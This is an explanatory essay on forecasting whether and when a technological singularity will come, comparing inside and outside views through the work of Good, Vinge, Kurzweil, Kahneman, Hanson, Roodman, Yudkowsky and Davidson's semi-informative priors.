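# Inside and outside views on when, and whether, a technological singularity will come

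## What the singularity is, and what inside and outside views are

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technical change, driven by machines that improve machines, becomes too fast for people to follow or foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value approaches infinity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the function in the technological case is the rate of progress. The mathematician John von Neumann was using the word by the 1950s. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about progress so fast that human affairs, as people know them, could not continue.

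Forecasters disagree about whether and when a singularity will come, and they argue in two ways. Some reason from the details of the case itself, especially how AI research proceeds. Others look at how comparable cases turned out. Each approach has led some people to expect rapid change and others to expect slow change or none.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Most later versions of the idea descend from an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than the people who built it, and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could then repeat the step. Good called the result an "intelligence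 explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition supports the first step fairly well, but it doesn't establish how much each machine will improve on the last or how long each redesign will take, and the explosion depends on both. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Any number of generations can fit within that time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If every redesign takes two years instead, ten generations take twenty years, and people have time to observe the changes.

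Good did guess how close together the levels of intelligence lie. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as clever as a person would be a waste of effort, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. None did, so he was wrong about the date, but this does not affect his argument.

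Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and added a claim about forecasting. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". His best analogy was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments much faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were the first to notice the forecasting problem, because they tried to extrapolate in detail and kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

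Vinge claimed that we can't forecast what life will be like after the singularity, but he thought we could forecast its arrival, and did so himself from the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought it could come through AI, large computer networks that "wake up", better interfaces that merge people with their machines, or biological improvements to the human brain. But he thought a singularity required superhuman intelligence, and that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches.

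In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) set the date of the singularity at 2045. The research group AI Impacts later rebuilt his calculation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second. He expects the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing by then, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That is about his estimate of the capacity of all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, he projects, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ computations per second, and one year's production will equal a billion times all human intelligence. This billionfold increase over about fifteen years implies that the computing power a thousand dollars buys will double about every six months.

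Kurzweil dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s and considers the change in the early 2030s too small to qualify. AI Impacts found it unclear why adding new machines equal to all of humanity every year would not transform society if adding a billion times as much would. The difficulty arises because Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is an exponential trend. An exponential does not reach infinity on any date, so it has no singular point and someone has to choose one.

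Software is the other gap. Kurzweil grants that hardware alone is not enough. He expects brain research to supply the missing understanding in time, because the resolution of brain scanning and the size of its databases were each doubling about once a year. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, disputed that the relevant understanding grows exponentially. Kurzweil has kept his dates all the same. Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book*, reports that the sequel still has the Singularity in 2045, with AGI by 2029. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level ability; definitions differ.)

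These three ideas share a name but do not fit together well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends his smooth curves past the arrival of superhuman machines, which is hard to reconcile with Good's sudden upswing and harder still with Vinge's claim that nobody can see beyond that point. The word is still used loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the singularity was under way and described it as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's sense of the word and far from Vinge's.

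### Whether, when and how fast

Forecasts of a singularity involve three questions. The first is whether one can happen at all. The second is when a stated level of AI will arrive, and forecasters call an answer to it, such as 2045, a timeline. The third is how fast AI will go from roughly human-level to far more capable, a transition known as takeoff.

Vinge distinguished the three better than many of his readers did. On whether a singularity would come, he allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all". He cited Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against thinking machines, and a 1992 workshop that could not agree on how far computers fell short of the brain. One minority there put the largest machines then available within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so the shortfall might be a factor of ten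 billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, and the result would be very powerful machines that never woke up.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge also expected the change to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first breakthrough, and mentioned a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours.

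A person's view of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't determine their view of how fast progress will be afterwards. One person may expect human-level AI within five years, followed by decades of gradual change while factories, laboratories and laws catch up. Another may expect human-level AI to take a century and the step beyond it to take a week. The two questions also depend on different evidence. A falling price of computation, for example, helps in estimating when human-level AI will arrive, but hardly helps in judging whether each redesign will be quicker than the last.

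### The curriculum team

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from the psychology of planning. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and had taught some trial lessons. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recounts asking everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. The guesses centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

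Kahneman then turned to Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, and asked about other teams that had started from nothing and reached the same stage. Fox knew of quite a few, about 40 percent of which had never finished. He could think of none among the rest that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman asked how the present team compared, and Fox said it was below average, but not by much. The team argued for a few minutes and carried on as if nothing had happened. It finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

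The two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the causes, plans and obstacles of the case at hand. The team knew how many chapters it meant to write and how long the first two had taken. Fox's answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out. Those cases, here the earlier curriculum teams, are the reference class. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in the reference class, so the base rate of giving up was 40 percent.

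Fox's own slip of paper had said about two years, like everyone else's. He knew the record of the other teams but had never connected it with his own team. Retelling the story in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) attributes this to how unnatural the exercise feels, because people have to set aside nearly everything they know about their plan and look at themselves as one point in a distribution. He also admits that he has told the story so often that he is unsure whether he remembers the event or the story. He does not rest his argument on the story, and he calls the closeness of Fox's figures to the outcome "a fluke".

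A better reason to distrust the inside view is that small risks add up. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky (1977) gave this reason in *Intuitive Prediction*, the report where they first distinguished an "internal" from an "external" approach. They observed that a builder finishes on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. Each mishap is unlikely, and the planner dismisses them one at a time. Yet with ten independent hazards of 10 percent each, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will occur. An external approach uses the delays of past projects, which already include the effects of such mishaps, so the planner doesn't have to predict which ones will occur.

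Kahneman and Tversky did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class, takes the expert's intuitive estimate, and moves from the average toward the estimate only as far as such intuitions deserve:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and actual outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time, which they convert to a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. The estimate would be the average of 4,000 if ρ were zero, and the editor's 12,000 if ρ were one. Nobody can calculate ρ from a track record for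 singularity predictions, because there are no past singularities to check them against.

### Where the outside view does better

The case for the outside view rests mostly on forecasts of cost, duration and demand for projects that resemble many finished ones. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, developed Kahneman and Tversky's proposal into a method called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that transport projects overran their cost forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. Rail passenger numbers were 51.4 percent below forecast, and cost forecasts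 had not improved in seventy years.

Those figures show how badly inside views do, but they are less direct evidence of how well outside views do. None of the several hundred forecasts that Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast. Still, when errors run in the same direction for seventy years, adding the usual overrun to the next estimate should remove most of the bias, provided the next railway resembles earlier ones. Flyvbjerg also describes some experimental support. One group of entering college students expected, on average, to outperform 84 percent of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20 percent lower.

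Flyvbjerg says the advantage is largest for projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology, such as a town's first tram line. He concedes that the right reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky had gone further. They listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among problems that are "essentially unique", where hardly any record of similar cases exists and the expert has only the details of the case to go on.

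A singularity looks much more like the leukemia cure than like the tram line, so an outside view would very probably miss one even if it were coming. Kahneman and Tversky openly accepted this limitation, because a fallible forecaster who can predict a few exceptional outcomes will also predict many that never happen.

They suggested getting around a missing reference class by changing the quantity being compared. New products in different industries, for example, are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage overrun. A forecaster of AI can similarly ask how long other ambitious research goals took, or how often the growth of the world economy has shifted to a new rate. These questions have answers, but the resulting forecast depends heavily on which class the forecaster chose, and that choice is itself a judgment about what AI resembles.

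### What people have come to mean by the words

In arguments about AI, some people use "inside view" for the view of those who work in AI research and "outside view" for the view of those who do not. Fox's example shows why this is a mistake, since he was an insider who gave the outside view. People inside and outside the field can use either kind of forecast. A laboratory researcher who counts how often past promises in the field came true is taking an outside view, and an economist who argues from the inner workings of a training run is taking an inside view. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, records another use, in which the inside view is what a person concludes alone and the outside view takes account of other people's disagreement.

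Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, thought the terms had drifted so far in meaning that they were harmful. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) lists what he had heard people call an outside view: reference class forecasting, deference to expert surveys or conventional wisdom, a "prior" that came from raw intuition, and what he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic, the feeling that talk of superhuman machines is probably wrong because it sounds like science fiction. His rough impression was that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all. Trend extrapolation and one well-known model of AI timelines appear on his lists for both views.

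Kokotajlo complained that reference class forecasting earned its reputation on cases with records, and that a person who says "on the outside view this seems unlikely" gives some of that reputation to what may be only a distaste for strange claims. He had met someone who argued that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would need a long record of past takeoffs to be useful. He did not object to any of the methods themselves, including the anti-weirdness heuristic, but he wanted people to name the one they were using.

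Some readers defended the old terms. One replied that the items in each list do have something in common, since the "outside" items concern patterns and the "inside" items concern mechanisms, and that keeping track of the difference helps. The same reader agreed that the label can make an argument seem stronger than it is, and gave as an example the economist Robin Hanson's model of successive eras of economic growth, which rests on very few transitions. Both points seem right. The distinction is worth keeping if it keeps its original meaning, which requires an outside view to have a reference class that someone else can inspect. Deference, intuition, distaste and bare trend lines do not qualify. Kurzweil falls between the two views because he extends a curve but also offers a causal explanation of why it will hold.

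### Four positions

The two views and the two expectations give four positions, and someone has argued for each. Good argued from mechanism to rapid change. Allen also argued from mechanism, but doubted that understanding of the mind would keep pace with hardware. Hanson expects another jump in growth because growth has jumped before. Tom Davidson, in a 2021 forecast for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the record of other research goals and technologies to estimate a low chance of AGI in the following fifteen years. "Rapid" and "slow" are crude labels because they mix timeline with takeoff. The positions classify arguments more than people, since one person can find two of them persuasive.

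| | Rapid change | Slow change, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Inside view | Good: a machine that outdoes people at design can design its own successor | Paul Allen: understanding of intelligence will not grow as fast as computing power |
| Outside view | Robin Hanson: the world economy has jumped to faster growth before and may do so again | Tom Davidson: comparable research goals give a low chance of early success |

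## The case from the history of economic growth

The world economy has grown for as long as people have existed, but at very different rates. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the rates form a pattern in which output doubles at a steady pace for a very long time, then switches to a pace more than a hundred times faster, as it has done at least twice. If the pattern holds, the economy may jump again within a century, to growth so fast that it would be a singularity whatever caused it. This forecast uses the earlier jumps as its reference class.

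### Three eras, fitted twice

Hanson needed a measure of output for periods before anyone kept accounts. Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, had built one from population estimates. He reasoned that most people in most centuries lived close to subsistence, so output rose and fell with the number of people. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, replaced the oldest of DeLong's figures with newer estimates from genetics. The resulting series has 54 data points from two million BC to the present, and the early ones are rough population estimates.

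He then fitted exponential curves, which double in a fixed time, to the series. One fit adds four of these curves together. The other uses three and allows each transition between eras to be sharp or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time, four-curve fit | Doubling time, three-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| (no obvious name) | 58 years | none |
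| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The 58-year era matches nothing in particular in history. Hanson suspected that it appeared only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. His three-curve fit therefore combines an old era x and a new era y as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the transition to the faster era more sudden, and an a near zero makes it more gradual. The best fit had an a of 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson found this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming.

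The two fits have the same number of adjustable parameters and describe the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. Hanson prefers the three-curve version. Oddly, the economy in that version doubles every 6.3 years in the industrial era, although the actual economy was doubling about every 15 years in 2000. He explains the gap by supposing that the world was still in the middle of a long, slow transition, and that the new era would not contribute more than the old one until 2020.

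### Dividing by the size of the jump

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumes that the next jump will be about as large as the earlier ones. In the three-curve fit, growth sped up about 246 times from hunting to farming and about 144 times from farming to industry. He gets a third jump, of about 152 times, by treating the evolution of animal brains as the era before hunting, because the largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days, so the next doubling time would be one of these:

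- 2,300 ÷ 246 ≈ 9 days
- 2,300 ÷ 152 ≈ 15 days
- 2,300 ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days

Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year.

The forecast's precision comes from the choice of curve. The four-curve fit splits the industrial transition into two smaller jumps, of about 15 times and 4 times, and the same division gives doubling times anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson's popular version has a similar problem. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he gives doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years, notes that the jumps were 250-fold and 60-fold, and concludes that the economy would soon double every week to every month. But 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. His range follows only if he starts from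 the 6.3 years of the three-curve fit. The forecast is much less exact than it looks, but it remains astonishing, since even doubling every three months would multiply output sixteenfold in a year.

Hanson estimates when the next jump will come by counting the doublings in each era. Output doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era. By 2008 it had doubled ten times in the industrial era, which would make the next jump overdue. If the industrial era instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain era did, the jump would come around 2075. His earlier paper tried several ways of counting and got dates from 1963 to 2162.

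Hanson tested the method by refitting his curves to data that stopped at 1900. The four-curve fit implied that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century; the actual figure was 37-fold. The three-curve fit implied only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial handover at 2060 instead of 2020. The industrial era was well under way by 1900, so these results, though respectable, don't show that the method can predict a jump.

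A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in the farming era who knew only about the jump from hunting. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246, the speedup from hunting to farming, the forecaster would have predicted an industrial doubling time of 3.7 years, within a factor of two of the fitted 6.3. But if the forecaster had also assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting had, they would have predicted that industry would begin around the year 3200. In this single trial, the method predicts the growth rate fairly well but misses the date by more than a thousand years. Hanson, too, considers his estimates of timing less reliable than his estimates of growth rates.

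### Hanson's dates

Hanson has given several dates over the years, based on different arguments. Two appeared in the same month. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), an email announcing his work on the growth eras, he wrote that a faster era might arrive within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he gave a date of roughly 2150.

The essay with the later date doesn't count jumps at all. It models the supply and demand for investment, and with Hanson's standard values its equations reduce to

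growth per person = (3% × σ − population growth) ÷ (1 − σ)

Here 3 percent is the rate at which people discount the future, and σ is the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the return that investors keep. In 1995, with population growing at 1.4 percent and σ at 68 percent, the formula gives growth of 2 percent a year. At a σ of 90 percent it gives 13 percent, and growth rises without limit as σ approaches 100 percent. Hanson put σ at 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. Extending that trend puts σ at 100 percent in about 2150.

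This is a weak basis for a date. Hanson inferred these fractions from growth rates rather than observing them, so the line just restates the fact that growth had sped up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in a published comment that the trend rested on three data points, plus one for 1750 that Hanson himself described as very crude. Hanson accepted the criticism. He said he had offered the extrapolation mainly to show where the economy had been within his model, and did not expect better data to keep following a straight line.

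The essay's more lasting contribution is its account of what a technology would have to do to bring the date forward. To raise growth a great deal, it would have to improve even the worst investments people still make. Making one thing very cheap is not enough, because other inputs become bottlenecks. If generating electricity cost nothing, customers would still owe most of their bill, which pays for transport. Hanson knew of no technology that met this requirement, but by 2008 he had a candidate in machines that could do most human mental work. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and people take decades to raise and train, while factories could make machine workers as fast as anyone wanted them.

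Hanson's later *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, from the years when GPT-3 was in the news, puts the argument in terms of factories. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything they need, including the workers, the economy could double every few months. Hanson also gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, and was fairly sure it would not come within thirty years. He based that date on what the economy pays for rather than on savings. AI earns a tiny share compared with human workers, and that share has grown very slowly. He added that impressive AI demonstrations, like those that persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983, have appeared every decade since 1950.

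Hanson's other recent estimates are also late. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded about ten years after his book on emulated brains, he said he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the book's future would take longer to arrive than he had hoped. So he expects an extremely fast transition that begins late. The growth eras support the speed better than the late start, since most of his ways of counting doublings make the jump overdue or due this century.

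### Why the whole world and not one project

The jump Hanson describes is a change in the growth of the world economy, and he doesn't expect a single AI project to get far ahead of everyone else. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that with each jump, the groups that started the new era gained less relative to others.

One explanation is that if a pioneer's lead lasts for a fixed fraction of the doubling time, and doubling times have shrunk much faster than human generations, then each new lead covers fewer generations in which to outbreed or outgrow the rest. Another is that people have become better at sharing information, so other groups can copy a new method that would otherwise spread only if those who had it displaced those who didn't. A third is that trading partners grow richer together. Britain began the Industrial Revolution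 but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a good deal on everyone outside it.

Hanson's readers replied that AI might break the pattern. A company can keep its code on a private server, while farmers can't hide a field. Two of the three reasons also wouldn't apply to an AI that has no need to share knowledge or trade with others. Hanson answered one of these readers that people who take the inside view always say the outside view leaves out something crucial. He may be right, but his three reasons are causes, and we can't tell from history whether they still operate in the case of AI. That depends on what AI is like.

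Hanson's better argument is that most innovations are small, so a project would need an extraordinarily large "lump" of innovation to outrun the world. He told AI Impacts that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not "lumpy" in any field. He also thinks self-improving loops are nothing new. At the start of his November 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he pointed out that some tools already help improve other tools, which help improve the first ones in turn, and that such cycles contribute to ordinary growth. In a later interview with Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 percent.

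### A curve that reaches infinity

The same history can also be drawn as one curve whose growth rate keeps rising. David Roodman, a researcher who worked for Open Philanthropy, fitted such a curve to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* gives the usual explanation, a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas raise output, and more output supports more people.

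In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output Y:

dY/dt = cY², so that Y = 1 / (c(T − t))

Here c is a constant and T is the fixed date at which output becomes infinite, a singular point that Kurzweil's exponential lacks. Output doubles every time the years remaining until T fall by half, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the example of ever-quicker redesigns that follows from Good's argument. An economy on this curve that has just taken twenty years to double will reach T in another twenty. Roodman's model is more flexible, because it estimates from the data how strongly growth responds to output and allows for random shocks. Taken literally, it implies that output will become infinite within this century.

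Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the curve has to fail before T. The forecast worth taking seriously is that growth would become very fast before the curve fails. Curves of this kind have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and put the date it reached infinity in their title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". World population growth has slowed since the 1960s. When Hanson fitted the same type of curve to world output, it reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his model based on eras.

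The larger problem is that growth has slowed since about 1970. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short essay based on DeLong's estimates, lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, the next took 100, and the next two took 40 each. The doubling that ended in 1960 took 20 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years and the one after that more than 20, whereas on Roodman's curve the doublings should have kept getting shorter.

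The most likely explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is demographic. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* observes that population growth falls at high levels of development, and that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require people to have children at a radically different rate. Once richer people stopped having more children, higher output no longer led to a larger population that could produce more ideas. AI could restore this feedback, since machines that do research would add ideas without population growth. But then the forecast of explosive growth depends on what AI will be able to do, and the historical growth curve no longer gives independent evidence for it.

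The slowdown also counts against Hanson, though less heavily. His four-curve fit implies that the economy should still double every 15 years, and the three-curve fit he prefers implies that the doubling time should have fallen to about 12 years by the mid-2020s. Actual growth has been slower than either. This doesn't rule out another jump, because in Hanson's account a new era begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and has almost no effect on the total until late. In his example of a jump in the early 2040s, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4 percent of its previous value in one year and by 6 percent in the next. Six years later the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence against a future jump, which also makes Hanson's theory hard to test in advance.

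Nobody can say with much confidence which picture fits the past better. Estimates of ancient population are so poor that the figures for around the year 1 could be off by a factor of two, which could erase most of what they seem to show about growth in that period. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by Ben Garfinkel, reviews the evidence. In the discussion of that review, one of the growth modelers, apparently Roodman, conceded that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might not offer more insight than verbal argument. Cold Takes replies that growth accelerated in the past under either picture. The view that steady growth is the rule, and that forecasts of an AI boom therefore need exceptional proof, considers only the last two centuries.

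That reply seems right as far as it goes, and it bears on a current dispute. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ less over AI than over the beliefs they start from. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. That would be a huge change for a rich country, but for the world as a whole it would be a return to roughly the pace of 1960 to 1975, when output doubled. Moll and Imas leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so they do not contradict Hanson, whose median estimate for human-level AI is later than either date.

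### Reference class tennis

Eliezer Yudkowsky also expects radical change, but thinks Hanson's way of arguing for it is unsound. Their dispute began on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situation resembles the arrival of AI closely enough to permit an outside view of its timing, and that anyone who tries to give a date is in trouble. Hanson suggested a reference class anyway, made up of past predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented. Forecasters could count how many of those events happened and how long they took.

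Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the answer when he chose his reference class. No source lists such predictions, so whoever collects them must decide which ones count and will tend to remember those that suit the thesis. Kahneman's curriculum team did not have this problem because its reference class was obvious. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for cases like that, where one can learn from a statistical paper or an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

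Yudkowsky later called this problem "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own (*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, 2010). A commenter called taw had grouped the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose a class, it would be the origin of life and the point at which human design began to replace evolution. That class implies that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look foolish. Each class supports the forecast its proponent already believed, and we won't know which comparison was apt until we see what happens.

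The objection is sound, and it applies to Yudkowsky's reference class as much as to the others, but the classes aren't equally bad. Taw's consists of beliefs, so it is evidence about how far to trust people who predict a new world, not about how economies behave. Yudkowsky's has two members and no measurements. Hanson's deserves more weight because he published his data and method. Others can therefore check his work and find that his two fits disagree, or that his preferred one overestimated recent growth.

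Yudkowsky's objection about the number of cases is stronger. He described experiments in which students expected to finish their essays ten days before a deadline but finished one day before, as they usually had. A forecaster who relies on that record is predicting one more case from a great many similar ones. Hanson has at most four cases, if the emergence of animal brains and of humans count alongside farming and industry, and they may not all be the same kind of event. Four cases can show that growth rates can change enormously, but not how much the size of a jump varies, and without knowing that, no one can put sensible error bars on the estimate of "two weeks".

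Hanson was less certain than his blog post suggests. When Yudkowsky asked him in November 2008 how surprised he would be if the series did not continue, Hanson put the chance at between a quarter and a half.

### When the causes change

The most interesting part of the 2008 debate was about whether a trend can continue after its causes are gone. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in the 1970s that a statistical relationship observed under one policy may disappear under another because people adjust their behavior. For instance, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, but once governments tried to use inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms came to expect the inflation and its effect on unemployment faded.

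Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning in criticizing Kurzweil's extrapolation of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in performance about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend, and their neurons have run at the same speed throughout. If minds that think a million times faster take over the engineering, the old doubling time is a poor guide to later progress.

Yudkowsky called this style of argument the "weak inside view". Like any inside view, it reasons from causes, but only far enough to predict the direction of a change. A forecaster using it might conclude that progress will speed up once machines do the research, without saying by how much or in what year. Yudkowsky thought this would avoid the mistakes of Kahneman's planners, who went wrong by being specific. He would trust it over a trend line when the argument rests on causes that underlie the trend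 and nearly all the considerations point the same way.

One reader pointed out that chip designers rely more on computers with each generation, yet the doubling time had not become shorter. The extra computing had gone into solving harder problems. Yudkowsky may still be right that progress would speed up, since a millionfold increase in thinking speed is far larger than anything chip designers had gained, but the size of the speedup depends on how quickly research gets harder. He also used the weak inside view to predict that one AI would improve itself locally, ahead of the rest of the world. The argument from faster engineers does not establish this much more specific claim, because competitors could have faster engineers too.

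The Lucas critique is very strong against a single smooth curve. Roodman's curve depended on larger output leading to larger populations, and when this stopped, growth no longer followed the curve. The critique is weaker against Hanson, because he does not extend the trend of the industrial era. He expects a new cause of growth to replace it, as new causes did before, and extrapolates only the size of the jumps and the amount of growth between them. But he has no theory of why a jump should be about 150-fold. He mentions models in which an economy must reach a certain scale before a faster kind of growth becomes possible. These would explain why jumps occur, but not why farming and industry should have brought speedups of similar size, or why AI should bring another.

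Hanson replied that causal theories deserve even more suspicion. In his comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay, he said that inside and outside views differ in degree. In his account, outside views use categories close to the surface, such as output and population, whose usefulness people have tested many times, while inside views use deeper categories and longer chains of inference, along which errors build up. Yudkowsky relied on the categories "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson asked him to examine how well other people had done when they used them. Hanson also denied trying to end the conversation, saying he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments.

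Hanson's request for a track record is fair given the history of AI predictions, including his own mistake in 1983. But his evidence that causal forecasts do worse comes mainly from people whose predictions of costs and completion dates were too exact and too optimistic, whereas Yudkowsky was defending only predictions of direction. In 2008 Yudkowsky tried to recall a past case in which such a prediction had contradicted a well-established trend, to see which had proved right, but he could not think of one.

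## The case from low base rates and ordinary technologies

Hanson infers from the historical record that a jump is coming, but most people who take an outside view of AI expect something slower. Some argue that ambitious research usually takes a long time, so AGI probably won't arrive soon. Others make the independent argument that new technologies take a long time to change an economy, so the effects of AGI will be gradual whenever it arrives.

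### Seventy years of trials

The most careful estimate based on the record of AI research comes from Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual date for the start of AI research. Every year this person is told the number of AI researchers, the computing power they used, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do or how they work. Davidson asks what probability this person should have assigned, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost.

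The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had worked on a similar problem. Suppose someone knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the daily chance of a sunrise is fixed but unknown, and at the outset equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The chance of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is 4/5 after three sunrises and 1001/1002 after a thousand.

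Laplace's rule can be applied to AGI by treating each year of AI research as a trial and each year without AGI as a failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. The rule then gives a 65/66 chance that the next year will be another, and about a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive within 16 years. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have put the chance of AGI at 50 percent in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten, which nobody familiar with research would believe. The 91 percent also depends on the arbitrary choice of a year as the unit. Two-year trials lower it to 83 percent, and one-month trials raise it to 99 percent.

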